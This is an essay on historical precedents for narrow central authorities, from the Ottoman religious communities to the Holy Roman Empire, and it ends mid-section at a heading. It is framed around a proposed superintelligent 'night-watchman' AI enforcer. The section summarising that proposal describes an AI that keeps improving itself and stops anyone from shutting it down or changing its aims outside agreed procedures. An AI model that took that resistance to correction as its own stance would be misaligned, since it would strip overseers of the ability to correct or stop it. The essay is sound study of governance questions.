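# Historical precedents for narrow central authority over autonomous communities

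## What a narrow central authority is, and the AI version of it

A narrow central authority is a centre that may act on a short list of matters and must leave the rest to the communities under it. The centre can be an emperor, a council of delegates or a parliament. The communities can be states, provinces, cities or religious bodies, and they count as autonomous if they make and apply their own rules on most matters. Such arrangements are common in political history. Ottoman sultans let Christian and Jewish leaders run marriage and worship for their own people. The Holy Roman Empire kept hundreds of princes, bishops and free cities under one emperor. The thirteen American states fought the Revolutionary War under a Congress that could not tax them. The European Union may legislate only where its treaties allow, and the members of the United Nations have made its Security Council responsible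 for keeping peace among states that otherwise govern themselves.

Some people who work on advanced AI propose an AI enforcer, a system with enough power to stop aggression between communities and a mandate limited to that task. No such system exists yet, but we can study how earlier central authorities with narrow mandates behaved, including those that exceeded their mandates and those that could not carry them out.

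### Four questions about any centre

Names are a poor guide to what a centre can do. Switzerland still calls itself a confederation, though it stopped being one in the 1840s. Four questions do better:

1. What may the centre act on?
2. Whom does it act on, governments or individuals?
3. Where do its money and force come from?
4. Who judges whether it has overstepped?

James Madison ran a similar examination in *Federalist 39* in January 1788, when opponents of the draft US Constitution complained that it would merge the states into one. He asked who had to consent to the new government, where its powers came from, whom they operated on, how far they extended and who could change them. He called an answer "federal" if it fit a compact of sovereign states and "national" if it fit a single people. Consent was federal, since only a state's own ratification could bind it. The source of powers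 was mixed, with a national House of Representatives and a federal Senate. The powers were mostly national in operation, because they reached individual citizens, but federal in extent, because they covered "certain enumerated objects only". Amendment was neither, as it took more than a majority of the states but fewer than all of them.

A central authority can act directly on every individual in its territory and still have only a few powers over them.

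Madison's view of who should judge disputes over the division of powers has held up less well. He accepted that the tribunal would sit under the central government, argued that without a tribunal the parties would end up fighting, and expected little dissent about where to put it. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) notes that federations often centralise through a federal court's interpretation of the constitution. This is one route to encroachment, where the centre takes powers that the agreed rules leave to the communities. The question of who judges also extends to who can amend the rules, since whoever can rewrite the list of powers does not need to win a dispute about what is on it.

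Whether a central authority has its own money and force is a separate question, because members can withhold both from an authority that has to ask for them. A community is shirking when it fails to give the money, troops or obedience it owes the common order.

The usual types of political order give different sets of answers:

| Type | What it may act on | Whom it acts on | Money and force | Who judges overstepping |
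|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary state | Anything | Individuals | Its own | The centre |
| Federation | Listed matters | Individuals, and sometimes member governments | Its own | Usually a federal court |
| Confederation | Tasks that members delegate | Member governments | Mostly the members' | The members, by veto or exit |
| Alliance | Usually defence | Member governments, through their promises | The members' | Each member for itself |
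| Indirect rule | Whatever the ruler reserves | Local leaders | The ruler's army, and tribute that local leaders collect | The ruler |

A unitary state may give its provinces extensive powers, but its central legislature can typically take them back at will. In a federation, neither level of government can change the division of powers alone. A confederation is the loosest of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its typical features, though not every confederation has all of them: members may leave, they can veto many central decisions, those decisions bind them but not their citizens directly, and the centre has no tax base or electorate of its own. Alexander Hamilton thought this arrangement hopeless, and in *The Federalist Papers* he called legislating for governments instead of individuals the "great and radical vice" of the American confederation of his day.

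An alliance barely has a centre. Under indirect rule, a ruler governs a population through its own leaders, who answer to the ruler. This can look like autonomy to the people living under it, but the ruler granted that autonomy and decides when it ends, as the last column shows. The communities in any of these orders need not have territory. Under non-territorial autonomy, people govern themselves as members of a group, wherever they live. Karl Renner and Otto Bauer worked out such schemes in the early twentieth century for scattered cultural minorities.

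How much power the centre has also depends on how the parties came under it. Federations that independent states form by pooling some of their powers usually have rules that constrain the centre. If a unitary state devolves power to head off unrest, its central government tends to keep broad powers. An AI enforcer that sovereign countries agreed to create would belong to the first group.

### Narrow by rule and narrow by weakness

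A central authority can leave its communities alone because it is required to or because it lacks the power to interfere. To help tell these cases apart, we can use a distinction from *State-Building* by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004). He separates the scope of a state's activities, meaning the range of functions it takes on, from the strength of its institutions, meaning its ability to enforce its own laws. A state's scope does not determine its strength, so a state with few functions may be strong or weak.

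A central authority can be narrow by rule, because its powers are limited, or narrow by weakness, because it can't enforce the powers it claims. A hypothetical council shared by five river towns illustrates the first kind. It owns armed boats, collects tolls and could occupy any of the towns within a week, but its charter allows it only to keep the river open, so it stays out of the towns' schools, courts and churches. The second kind could be a mountain king who claims the right to regulate prices, marriages and prayers in nine villages. He has forty soldiers, and his tax collectors reach two of the villages in a good year, so the other seven run their own affairs.

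Villagers might notice little difference between a king too weak to rule them and a council limited by a charter. The difference would show if the centre suddenly became rich. A king who gained four thousand soldiers would probably end village self-rule within months, whereas if the council gained more boats, self-rule would depend on whether the charter held.

Most real central authorities have been limited both by law and by a lack of means, and this is the main hazard in reasoning from them to AI. A medieval emperor who respected his cities' liberties may have done so because the law required it or because he could not afford a siege. Only the first reason applies to an AI enforcer that nobody can defeat.

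### Nozick's night watchman and his framework for utopia

The AI proposals take their vocabulary from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends the night-watchman state, an idea from classical liberalism in which the state only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He argued that a state that did more would violate individual rights.

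Even a state this small does two things that a private security firm does not. It claims the sole right to decide who in its territory may use force, and commits to punishing people who use force without permission. It also protects everyone, including those who cannot pay, so some people pay for the protection of others. Nozick considered an "ultraminimal" state that kept the monopoly but protected only its customers, and argued from that to a state that protects everyone. The monopoly matters most here because even a protector with a very modest mandate has to be stronger than anyone who might break the peace.

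The last part of the book argues for the same state in a different way. Nozick asked his readers to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and Moses, among many others, living in one ideal society. He found it incredible that one kind of community could be best for all of them, and even more incredible that anyone yet knew enough to describe it. His alternative was a "framework for utopia", in which people start whatever communities they like, try them out and leave the ones that don't suit them. A community that can't keep its members has to change or shrink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this as a discovery procedure, which finds out which communities suit which people when no planner could know in advance.

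The communities can be as illiberal as their members will put up with. A kibbutz may require equal sharing, and a strict religious town may restrict what people read. A common protector is responsible for stopping communities from invading one another, settling disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and securing each person's right to leave. Nozick declared the framework equivalent to the minimal state, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he also wrote that the framework might have no central authority.

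Protecting the right to leave involves the protector in hard cases. A community may have paid for someone's education on the understanding that they would stay and work there, or it may want to punish an offence committed by the person leaving. Children may never learn that other communities exist. Nozick raised these cases and left them open. The philosopher Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, adds that stable membership proves little, since people may stay because they love the place, because moving would cost too much, or because someone is forcing them. Nozick wanted only the first. Bader also examines three of Nozick's arguments for the framework and finds them all inadequate. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further and prefers anarchy. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on a libertarian blog, Kukathas objects that even a minimal state must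 tax, and that the tax could stifle communities that produce little surplus.

Nozick wanted a central authority strong enough to keep the peace among communities, and he saw that someone would have to control it. He set that problem aside, saying he had nothing to add to what others had written about federations, confederations, and checks and balances. According to *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026), Nozick's many-community world has become close to a consensus picture of a good future among several research communities concerned with advanced AI, but hardly anyone has systematically studied how such a world would work.

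### Neyman's night-watchman AI

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman applies the night-watchman idea to countries instead of citizens. Neyman (2025) proposes that a leading power or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than people, and limit its role to keeping world peace.

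The proposal assumes that researchers have already learned to build AI systems they can trust, but Neyman still expects a frightening period. Small groups could use powerful AI for bioterrorism if it spreads widely, and if only a few actors have it, those falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive lead. He thinks the plan best fits a scenario in which the United States and China are racing and AI goes from modestly helping with human decisions to superintelligence within a year or two. The enforcer could then be the main part of a treaty that prevents an all-out race.

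Its main duty would be to prevent large-scale aggression and catastrophe, such as invasions, genocide or the release of a deadly virus. National police would still handle ordinary murders. In Neyman's example, Russia prepares to attack Poland. The system detects the preparations and warns Russia that the attack will fail, because the system is much stronger. A rational government would give up at that point. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the system destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman concedes that the founding powers might have to write in exceptions to get everyone to sign, and he mentions one with regret, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

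All this requires surveillance, which Neyman wants to intrude as little as the job permits. An army massing on a border is easy to spot, while a bioterrorist at work is harder, though Neyman guesses not all that hard.

The biggest threat to the enforcer would be another superintelligence, so the enforcer would block training runs that might produce one, or audit the new system, perhaps with close oversight of its training, to ensure it would not do anything the enforcer would want to prevent. Because countries will want powerful AI of their own, Neyman argues that the enforcer must keep improving itself so that it can safely tolerate increasingly powerful AI in others. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It would also stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed in advance.

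Some of the remaining duties go well beyond a night watchman's. The system would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. Neyman compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives up Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. The signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading. The system would also block extortion and other underhand tactics in negotiations between countries. Finally, it would work against lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time, such as authoritarian rule enforced by AI. This last duty fits poorly with the others because it requires the system to judge how a country governs itself, and a narrow centre by definition does not make such judgments.

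No founding document could settle every case, so Neyman considers ways to interpret it, as courts interpret statutes. One option is a panel of people, AI systems, or people assisted by AI. Another is to write the method of interpretation into the system's own instructions. The system might simulate a named panel and follow the agreement that panel would reach, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. Neyman thinks amendment should be possible but hard, requiring a consensus of the major powers, who could also retire the system. Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States or China, because both may matter little in a century.

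Neyman describes two steps by which rival powers could agree to an AI enforcer. They would first agree on a text that sets out its duties, similar to the "model specs" AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. Then they would get enough access to the building process to check that the system follows the text and that nobody has hidden a back door in it. His precedent for the first step is the bargaining over the US Constitution. The states disagreed about substance, especially the slave trade, and about procedure, especially whether representation should be equal or proportional. They settled because they all stood to gain a great deal from union, and because many possible compromises were better than no union. Neyman thinks that peace in a dangerous time offers the major powers a similar gain, and that AI could help them find the terms. Countries might later form a world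 government by consent, much as the states formed theirs, and the enforcer would not prevent it.

The analogy explains well why parties with a common interest strike a deal, but it only partly fits the kind of centre they would get. Like the American federal government, the enforcer would have a list of powers and would reach individuals as well as governments, since it would have to stop bioterrorists and companies training forbidden models. The founding powers might supply its forces at the start. Later it would have its own strength and perhaps its own income, so no member could rein it in by withholding troops or money, and only its rules would keep it narrow. Neyman leaves open whether people would judge if it had overstepped, or whether the system itself would do so by simulating people.

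### Four tests of success

Whether a past order succeeded depends on what one wanted from it. Four tests apply to each of the historical cases:

1. The order survived.
2. The centre stayed narrow, without encroachment on what the rules left to the communities.
3. Peace held between the communities.
4. The communities kept their self-rule.

A case can pass one test and fail another. The river council might keep to its charter for two hundred years while the towns burn each other's barns, because the charter covers only boats. Or it might end the barn-burning permanently by occupying all five towns, which would bring peace but end self-rule. The second and fourth tests can also give different results, if the council behaves perfectly but the largest town absorbs the smallest. Survival is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to overrate, since an order can continue after the peace it was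 meant to keep has broken down.

None of the four shows how a community treats its own members. A town can run all its own affairs and still treat its residents badly, which is why Nozick wanted the protector to guarantee that they could leave.

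## The Ottoman Empire and autonomy for religious communities

The Ottoman Empire began around 1300 as a small principality in north-western Anatolia and came to rule the Balkans, Anatolia, Egypt and much of the Arab world. About two-thirds of its people were Muslims, and most of the rest were Christians and Jews. The sultans let these minorities keep their own clergy and settle marriage, divorce and inheritance under their own religious law, wherever in the empire they lived. It is the best-known historical example of non-territorial autonomy. The sultan could withdraw the autonomy he granted, whereas the Protestants and Catholics of the Holy Roman Empire held their rights under a peace treaty.

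Istanbul, the capital, illustrates how self-rule can work without borders. In 1844 officials counted 496 Muslim neighbourhoods there, along with 54 Orthodox and 34 Armenian parishes and 18 Jewish congregations, all overlapping. The historian Masayuki Ueno (2022), in *In Pursuit of Laicized Urban Administration*, describes people of different religions sharing streets while belonging to separate local communities. Next-door neighbours could take their paperwork to different clergy.

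### The textbook account and its critics

Textbooks used to say that after Sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople, now Istanbul, in 1453, the Ottomans divided non-Muslims into three communities, called *millets*. In this account, the Orthodox patriarch of Constantinople governed all Orthodox Christians, whether they spoke Greek, Serbian or Arabic. An Armenian patriarch governed the Armenians, and a chief rabbi governed the Jews. Each community ran its own courts and schools and collected its own taxes, and its head answered to the sultan. This arrangement supposedly survived until the empire fell, and many scholars thought its tolerance explained why the empire lasted so long. According to Ueno's *Burying the Millet System*, Alford Carleton first proposed the theory in 1937, and H.A.R. Gibb and Harold Bowen popularised it in 1957. Some political scientists and sociologists still cite it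 as a model of coexistence.

In 1982 the historian Benjamin Braude attacked what he called the system's "foundation myths". He argued that writers had projected nineteenth-century arrangements back onto the fifteenth century. Later research has supported him on the dates. In the early centuries, the patriarchs of Constantinople had limited powers over a limited area. Istanbul's Jews chose their own chief rabbi, but the government did not give a chief rabbi a charter of appointment until 1835, some 380 years after the supposed settlement.

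Braude's critique left room for a milder version of the theory, in which "millet" became an official legal status in the nineteenth century. State documents give little support to that either, and the term seems to have spread largely through the communities themselves rather than being imposed by the state, as historians had thought. Ottoman scribes had long used the word loosely, for a religion or for a people. In patriarchs' charters, eighteenth-century scribes called the people a patriarch governed a *taife*, or group. "Millet" became common in documents about the Armenians from around 1805, probably because the Armenian church used it in its petitions and the scribes copied the wording. By then the word also meant "nation" in the modern sense, which suited the Armenians because they were divided between rival churches. The Orthodox patriarchate apparently avoided it, since talk of a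 Greek nation was dangerous while Greeks and Serbs were in revolt. When the government recognised the Protestants by edict in 1850, it called them a *cemaat*, or congregation.

The Ottoman government made many separate deals with the clergy, and the terms depended on what it needed from them at the time. There was no founding settlement for later sultans to keep or break.

### Charters, payments and Catholic missions

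Ueno divides the Ottoman government's relationship with the churches into three periods. Until the late seventeenth century, the government valued them mainly as sources of revenue. From then until the early nineteenth century, it also wanted the clergy to stop Catholic missionaries from converting its subjects. From the mid-nineteenth century, it increasingly saw the clergy as a threat and tried to control them.

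The sultan usually granted religious leaders their authority through a charter of investiture called a *berat*. A patriarch or bishop paid tribute to the treasury, and in return the charter confirmed him in office, defined the people under his authority and set out his rights and exemptions, including the right to collect money from his flock. Ueno (2025), in *Purifying Istanbul*, treats this as a kind of tax farming, in which someone pays the treasury for the right to collect a tax and recovers the cost from taxpayers. An office in the finance department kept records of the charters.

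The Ottoman state and the church hierarchy both gained from this arrangement, and neither had to believe in tolerance. The treasury received money without sending collectors into every parish. A bishop got the sultan's backing against rivals and against believers who would not pay. He had no comparable protection against the sultan, who had issued the charter and decided what it meant.

In the 1690s the empire was losing a long war against a coalition of Christian powers, and officials became more worried about Catholic missionaries. Thousands of Armenians were converting to Catholicism, and many worshipped in Istanbul churches meant for European residents. The government responded by widening the territory of the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchates and urging the patriarchs to watch their members. The patriarchs were glad to help, since every convert was a loss to them too. They still paid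 for their charters, but they now also had a police function, and their power over their communities grew because the sultan wanted them to use it.

### How the Greek revolt strengthened the patriarchs

The bargain changed again in the 1820s, in an episode that Ueno has reconstructed from the Ottoman archives. In March 1821 an uprising began in Wallachia and Moldavia, in what is now Romania and Moldova, and spread to the Morea, the southern peninsula of Greece. The government suspected a Russian plot. Orthodox Christians made up more than a fifth of Istanbul's population, and officials feared that they would rise too. The government executed the Orthodox patriarch, whom it held responsible for the revolt, along with many Greek notables. It also told Muslim men to carry arms, which encouraged mob attacks on Christians, and took no strict measures to stop the violence until June.

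The government tried, to some extent, to bypass the clergy and deal with their people directly. Officials listed the non-Muslims staying in the city's inns, expelled those who could not find someone to vouch for them, and put a Muslim superintendent in each inn. But they soon needed help from the clergy, whom they distrusted. They told the new patriarch to summon the Orthodox members of each guild and have them vouch for one another. The resulting lists disappointed Sultan Mahmud II because several large guilds, including the carpenters, butchers and tavern keepers, had never turned up.

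Officials and Orthodox clerics then went through the city together. Their registers from April 1821 mainly recorded who had vouched for whom. By autumn they were recording each man's birthplace, occupation and marital status, and in some districts his height, eye colour and facial hair. One surviving register lists 1,687 men in two districts.

The government also began to control travel. In the autumn of 1821 it required Orthodox Christians to carry an internal passport, and in November it extended the rule to everyone entering or leaving Istanbul, partly because it believed Greek agents were travelling in disguise. Judges in the Islamic courts issued the passports. By 1824 officials had found that people from rebel areas had obtained passports and were moving in and out of the capital. A Muslim judge usually had no way to verify a Christian applicant's identity, but a parish priest often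 did. From 1824 Orthodox and Armenian applicants therefore needed a certificate of identity from their patriarchate before going to the judge.

This gave the patriarchs control over something ordinary people needed. It also made them answerable for everyone they vouched for, and after the execution of 1821 they were unlikely to refuse the job.

Other communities soon wanted or acquired a recognised head. The "Latin subjects" were Catholics whose ancestors were already Catholic when they came under Ottoman rule. In 1827 Natali, the Istanbul agent for the Latins of the Aegean island of Syros, petitioned the government on behalf of Latins across the empire, contrasting their loyalty with the Greek revolt. The government made him their official representative and appointed a Muslim superintendent alongside him. The superintendent's post later disappeared. Ueno suggests that it had become unnecessary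 because only someone from the community could vouch for its members.

Armenians who had converted to Catholicism did much worse. After British, French and Russian warships defeated the Ottoman fleet at Navarino in October 1827, officials turned on subjects with European ties. In 1828 they ordered the Armenian patriarch to take a census of Istanbul's Armenians and list the Catholics separately. The government then used the lists to exile thousands of people who refused to return to the Armenian Church, so by complying the patriarch proved his loyalty and removed his rivals.

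France intervened, and in 1830 the two governments agreed that the exiles could return and would no longer be under the Armenian patriarch. The negotiators spent little time on worship or internal government and argued mainly about who would be the intermediary between the Catholics and the state. The Ottomans wanted a Muslim official and the French wanted a patriarch. They settled on an official for the time being and an elected bishop later. By 1834 the Catholics' head had taken the title of patriarch. When the official gazette declared him equal to the other patriarchs, the Jews of Istanbul asked for the same recognition. The chief rabbi received a charter in 1835, which brought a duty to pay tribute.

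Ueno concludes that the familiar arrangement of parallel communities, each with one official head, arose from growing suspicion of non-Muslims rather than from tolerance. The sequence of events supports this well for Istanbul, but practice in distant provinces may have differed. His evidence also comes mostly from government papers, which record what officials feared better than what the communities valued.

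### A more favourable reading

*The Ottoman Millet System* (Barkey and Gavrilis, 2016) counts the arrangement as a successful case of non-territorial autonomy. Barkey and Gavrilis argue that Ottoman rulers understood that they could not and should not make their subjects alike. The rulers negotiated case by case with religious leaders, and the Jewish, Orthodox and Armenian communities survived for centuries as a result. Barkey and Gavrilis think that autonomy attached to persons suited scattered minorities. A province for each community would have been hard to draw in a city like Istanbul.

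Like Ueno, Barkey and Gavrilis describe improvised bargains, and they accept that the arrangement served the rulers' strategic goals and kept minorities under state control. They differ from Ueno mainly in how much weight they give to toleration. Both accounts can be right about different periods, since a ruler may tolerate a community for generations and then find its leaders useful for surveillance.

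Barkey and Gavrilis also raise a general difficulty with non-territorial autonomy. A territorial government can usually tell whose rules apply from where someone is. If rules follow membership, the state must create a process for documenting who the members are, as the political scientists Stephen Deets and Sherrill Stroschein, whom they cite, point out. The registers of the 1820s had harsher purposes, but any ruler who wants to apply different laws to neighbours needs such a list, and usually needs the communities' help to compile it.

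### The cost of taking a privilege back

Although the sultan could legally withdraw what he had granted, his officials spent much of the nineteenth century trying to recover one task from the clergy, issuing identity certificates. Ueno traces this effort through the office of *muhtar*, or lay headman, which the government introduced in Istanbul's neighbourhoods and parishes in 1829. Muslim headmen took over record-keeping from the imams with little trouble, but the government placed non-Muslim headmen under their own religious authorities because it had no better network to use.

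Records and checks were often poor. In 1835 the government complained that people were settling, leaving and dying without anyone recording it. In 1858 it discovered that the Orthodox patriarchate had contracted out the issuing of certificates to people who charged very high fees and skipped the background checks. Officials declared that non-Muslims should follow the same procedure as Muslims, but backed down because many Christian headmen could not write Turkish in Arabic script and the patriarchate held the family records. The government told headmen and guild wardens to prepare the certificates but left the patriarchate to check them.

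Relations worsened after the empire lost a war with Russia in 1878. Nationalist movements were growing among its Christian subjects, with some clergy involved, and officials wanted closer control over who travelled where. Around that time they tried to transfer the certificates to the city government. The plan failed because the patriarchates demanded compensation for lost fees, which the nearly bankrupt treasury could not afford.

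In an 1888 report, Mustafa Ziver, the official in charge of relations with non-Muslim clergy, explained that the state had made the clergy responsible for certificates before it had a municipality or a census of its own. New laws had since required certificates for more and more transactions, so a Christian who fell out with his church could struggle to get ordinary business done. Ziver wanted to pay the headmen from city funds and cut their ties to the churches, which he expected to halve the clergy's harmful influence.

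A dispute over the Orthodox patriarchate's privileges confirmed his analysis two years later. The patriarchate closed its religious institutions and stopped issuing certificates, so its members could not transfer property. The government compromised with both the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchates that autumn because it feared that a longer dispute would bring in foreign powers.

Officials had more success when they went around the clergy. In 1883 the Armenian patriarchate asked the city to dismiss a headman named Mgrdich Ağa, whose parishioners said they were satisfied with him. The city refused. Over the following years the government insisted that residents elect their headmen and the state appoint them, with no role for the patriarchate. The patriarchate protested that elected parish boards already represented the residents, but the cabinet ruled against it.

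A grant that a ruler can legally revoke may be hard to revoke once he depends on the people who hold it. The clergy had no army, but they had records, language skills, the trust of their members and the possibility of foreign help. These advantages protected the clergy's privileges better than they protected ordinary members, because the state could set those members' interest in local self-rule against the patriarch's interests.

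### Choice of law and foreign protection

Foreign powers were able to intervene in these disputes partly because Ottoman rule also let Christians and Jews choose between courts. The economist Timur Kuran (2004), in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities*, traces this freedom to the Pact of Umar, an arrangement attributed to an early Muslim caliph. Islamic courts had sole authority over crimes and over any dispute involving a Muslim. In other matters, Christians and Jews could use their own religious courts or go before a *kadi*, an Islamic judge.

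Religious minorities often used Islamic courts, although the textbook account implies that they stayed in their own. In seventeenth-century Kayseri, a town in central Anatolia, Greeks and Armenians took financial and commercial disputes to the Islamic court about as often per head as Turks did. The historian Najwa Al-Qattan searched the Islamic court registers of Damascus for 1775 to 1860 and found no mention of any Christian or Jewish court.

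Kuran gives several reasons why Christians and Jews used Islamic courts. A kadi (Islamic judge) could enforce his decisions better than a rabbi or bishop could, and his registers were the best proof of ownership. More damagingly for the communities, a person could switch to the kadi after making an agreement under another law. For example, if two Jewish merchants formed a partnership under Jewish law and later quarreled over the profits, the one who would get a larger share under Islamic law could take the case to the kadi, and his partner could not stop him. A contract sealed by a kadi avoided this risk because both parties had to agree to move it to another court.

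A daughter who would inherit little or nothing under Jewish or Orthodox rules could go to the kadi, an Islamic judge, and claim a share of the estate under Islamic law. Rabbis and bishops threatened to excommunicate members who did this, but they also brought their own rules closer to Islamic law, for instance by letting daughters inherit some property. The communities' laws gradually became more Islamic, though no sultan had ordered it. A central authority can weaken self-rule just by offering a stronger court that members of the communities are free to use.

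The choice of courts became far more valuable in the eighteenth century. Under treaties called capitulations, Europeans in the empire lived under their own consuls' law. Ambassadors could extend this status to local Christians and Jews by obtaining a licence for them, also called a *berat*. The licences were originally for interpreters and other staff, but ambassadors and consuls began to sell them to merchants. A licensed merchant, or protégé, paid a 3 per cent import tax instead of 10 per cent and could use European courts when no Muslim was involved. Kuran argues that this gave protégés access to modern banking, insurance and large, durable companies, which Islamic law did not support. Muslims had no such option and fell behind. In 1884 only three of the 33 exporters in the Black Sea port of Trabzon were Turks, though Muslims made up just over half the town's population.

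The economic historian Cihan Artunç accepts that protégés came to dominate trade with Europe but doubts that better law was the reason. In *The Price of Legal Institutions*, Artunç (2015) compiled the prices of British and French licences and found them high. Some merchants held several, which let them switch between courts. Marginal Revolution's *Cihan Artunç is studying legal pluralism in the Ottoman Empire* reproduces the abstract of a related paper, in which he models trade under many legal systems. In the model, traders invest less when they do not know which court will enforce a contract. Those who can choose among several courts have an advantage even if none of the courts has better law, so traders with fewer options leave the market. Artunç adds that the pattern did not reverse when the Ottomans adopted the French commercial code in 1850. This weakens the case that poor law was the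 main problem.

Artunç and Mohamed Saleh later tested the two explanations in *The Demand for Extraterritoriality* (2023), using evidence from Egypt, an autonomous Ottoman province where more than fifteen consular courts had overlapping powers. A plaintiff had to sue a foreigner in that foreigner's consular court. An Egyptian who won a case against a French merchant might face an appeal in Aix, in southern France. One remedy was to become a protégé of the trading partner's country, so that the same law applied to both parties.

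Few Christian and Jewish merchants became protégés under European law, which suggests that the quality of that law was not the main attraction. Artunç and Saleh found only 600 to 1,000 protégés in the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868, about 7 to 8 per cent of local non-Muslims in Cairo and Alexandria. European countries that made their business law more liberal did not attract more of them. Contact with Europeans mattered much more. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of Europeans in a man's occupation doubled his chance of being a protégé, from a baseline of 3 per cent, and a similar rise in the share of European neighbours increased it by 75 per cent.

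The censuses do not record contracts, so contact with Europeans is only a stand-in for doing business with them. Egypt may also have been unusual. Kuran cites figures of 200,000 people under Austrian protection by the end of the eighteenth century and 120,000 under Russian protection by 1808, including families, and an Egyptian census cannot disprove numbers for the rest of the empire. But it does make it look less likely that people sought foreign protection en masse to get better law. LSE's *Semi-colonial institutions and legal plurality in Egypt* (2024) adds that the confusion in Egypt ended only with a comprehensive reform that created Mixed Courts in 1875 for disputes between people of different nationalities.

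Under either explanation, legal choice was unequal, and it gave foreign governments a way to intervene. European governments moved from protecting individual merchants to claiming a right to protect entire communities. France claimed to protect the Catholics, Britain the Protestants and Russia the Orthodox. Reducing a patriarch's privileges could now bring a sultan into dispute with a great power, and Christians who appealed for outside help could be seen as foreign agents.

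### Equal citizenship, nationalism and mass violence

In 1839 an imperial edict began to replace the old ranking of Muslims above non-Muslims with a common status as Ottoman subjects. The Reform Edict of 1856 explicitly promised equality. It also required the religious communities to reform their own administration, and in the 1860s the state approved written constitutions for them. Subjects were to be equal as individuals while still belonging to separate, officially recognised communities.

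The aims of equality and recognition for separate communities conflicted. Equality weakened the case for special privileges, which the clergy then defended more strongly. Each group that won recognition set a precedent for others to claim it. The Protestants separated from the Armenians in 1850. In 1870 the government approved a separate Bulgarian church, which divided Orthodox Christians along national lines and set Greek and Bulgarian clergy against each other in Macedonia. The Vlachs, a Romance-speaking people of the Balkans, gained recognition in 1905. No rule established whether faith, language or history made a group a community, so the decision remained with the government and whichever foreign power was pressing it.

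Meanwhile, nationalists offered people a state of their own, which religious autonomy could not. Serbs had revolted in 1804 and Greeks in 1821, and by 1878 Serbia, Greece, Romania and Montenegro were all independent. Muslim refugees from lost territories arrived in Anatolia, and many Muslims came to see the remaining Christians as a danger. Massacres in 1894–96 killed tens of thousands of Armenians, and possibly more than 200,000. The Armenian genocide began in 1915, during the First World War, when the nationalist government of the Committee of Union and Progress started deporting the Armenians of Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Ottoman forces and irregulars murdered many of them, and others died of hunger, exposure and disease. Estimates of the dead range from over 600,000 to 1.5 million.

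The communal arrangement helped keep religious membership central to a person's legal identity, and it gave the state practice in sorting people by religion. The expulsion of 1828, with its separate register of Armenian Catholics, showed how easily an administrative list could be used for deportation. Religious privileges also gave foreign powers a pretext to intervene, which made community leaders look disloyal. Since the economic gains of the nineteenth century went disproportionately to Christians and Jews, unequal access to courts probably added to Muslim resentment.

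Communal autonomy does not by itself explain the mass killing of Armenians in 1915. Jews also had a recognised head and internal self-rule, and the Ottoman government did not try to destroy them. The arrangement had existed for centuries, including long periods when people of different religions lived together without violence on this scale. Territorial loss, nationalism, war and the decisions of the men in power explain much more.

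The arrangement's clearest failure was that it gave a community no protection once the government wanted to destroy it. Armenian leaders could bargain as long as officials needed their certificates or feared a European reaction. By 1915 the empire was at war with Russia, Britain and France, and the government no longer wanted the Armenians' cooperation. In 1916 it exiled the Armenian patriarch and annulled the constitution under which the community had governed itself since 1863.

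## The Holy Roman Empire and enforcement by the members

Members of the Holy Roman Empire had more legal protection than the Armenians of 1915, since the Ottoman government could set aside any law the Armenians appealed to. From 1495, the Empire's members lived under shared laws that the emperor could not change alone, and shared courts heard complaints against even powerful princes. But the Empire had almost no armed force of its own, so when a court ruled against one member, other members had to enforce the judgment.

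The Empire traced its origins to Charlemagne's coronation in 800. Its medieval rulers also claimed northern Italy and Burgundy, but by 1495 its institutions mainly concerned the German lands. At its peak it had around three hundred members, ranging from large principalities such as Saxony and Bavaria to bishoprics, abbeys and towns of a few thousand people. A small group of princes, the electors, chose the emperor, and from 1438 they almost always chose a member of the Habsburg dynasty, which ruled Austria.

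The members, known as the imperial estates, met in an assembly called the Diet, which had separate colleges for electors, princes and cities. A resolution with the emperor's assent bound every member, including those who had stayed away. Haferkamp (2012) explains in *Holy Roman Empire* that the reforms of 1495 left the emperor few powers he could use without the Diet. He could ennoble people, confer academic degrees and charter universities.

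### The ban on private war

Medieval German nobles had a legal right to feud. A knight with a grievance could send his opponent a formal challenge and then burn the opponent's villages. On 7 August 1495, at a Diet in Worms, King Maximilian I and the estates permanently abolished this right and required people with quarrels to go to court. The text, in *Imperial Reform (1495)* from German History in Documents and Images, forbids people of every rank to make war on others, besiege them or seize even a hamlet, and forbids anyone to feed or shelter those who do.

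The penalty was the imperial ban, a form of outlawry. Anyone could seize a banned man and his property without legal risk, and his fiefs reverted to his overlord. Maximilian also gave up the power to lift a ban without the injured party's consent.

The law relied on neighbours for enforcement. Everyone within call had to chase a robber "as though the injury were their own". If the robber had a fortress or strong protectors, the court's chief judge would take the matter to the king and the annual assembly of the estates, who were supposed to send help.

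The same Diet tried to raise money for common defence and law enforcement through a direct tax, the Common Penny. A person with property worth 500 florins owed half a florin a year, and one with 1,000 florins owed a whole florin. Those aged 15 or older with less than 500 florins owed a twenty-fourth of a florin. The richest owed more than a florin but chose how much more. Parish priests were to collect the money, and seven treasurers in Frankfurt would hold it. The king would appoint one treasurer, and different groups of estates would appoint the others.

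The tax failed. The Diet renewed it several times, the last in 1544, and then returned to an older system in which each member owed a fixed number of horsemen and foot soldiers, or the money to pay them. Shirking was hard to punish. The Empire could sue a member that sent nothing, but it then depended on other members to enforce the judgment.

### Two supreme courts

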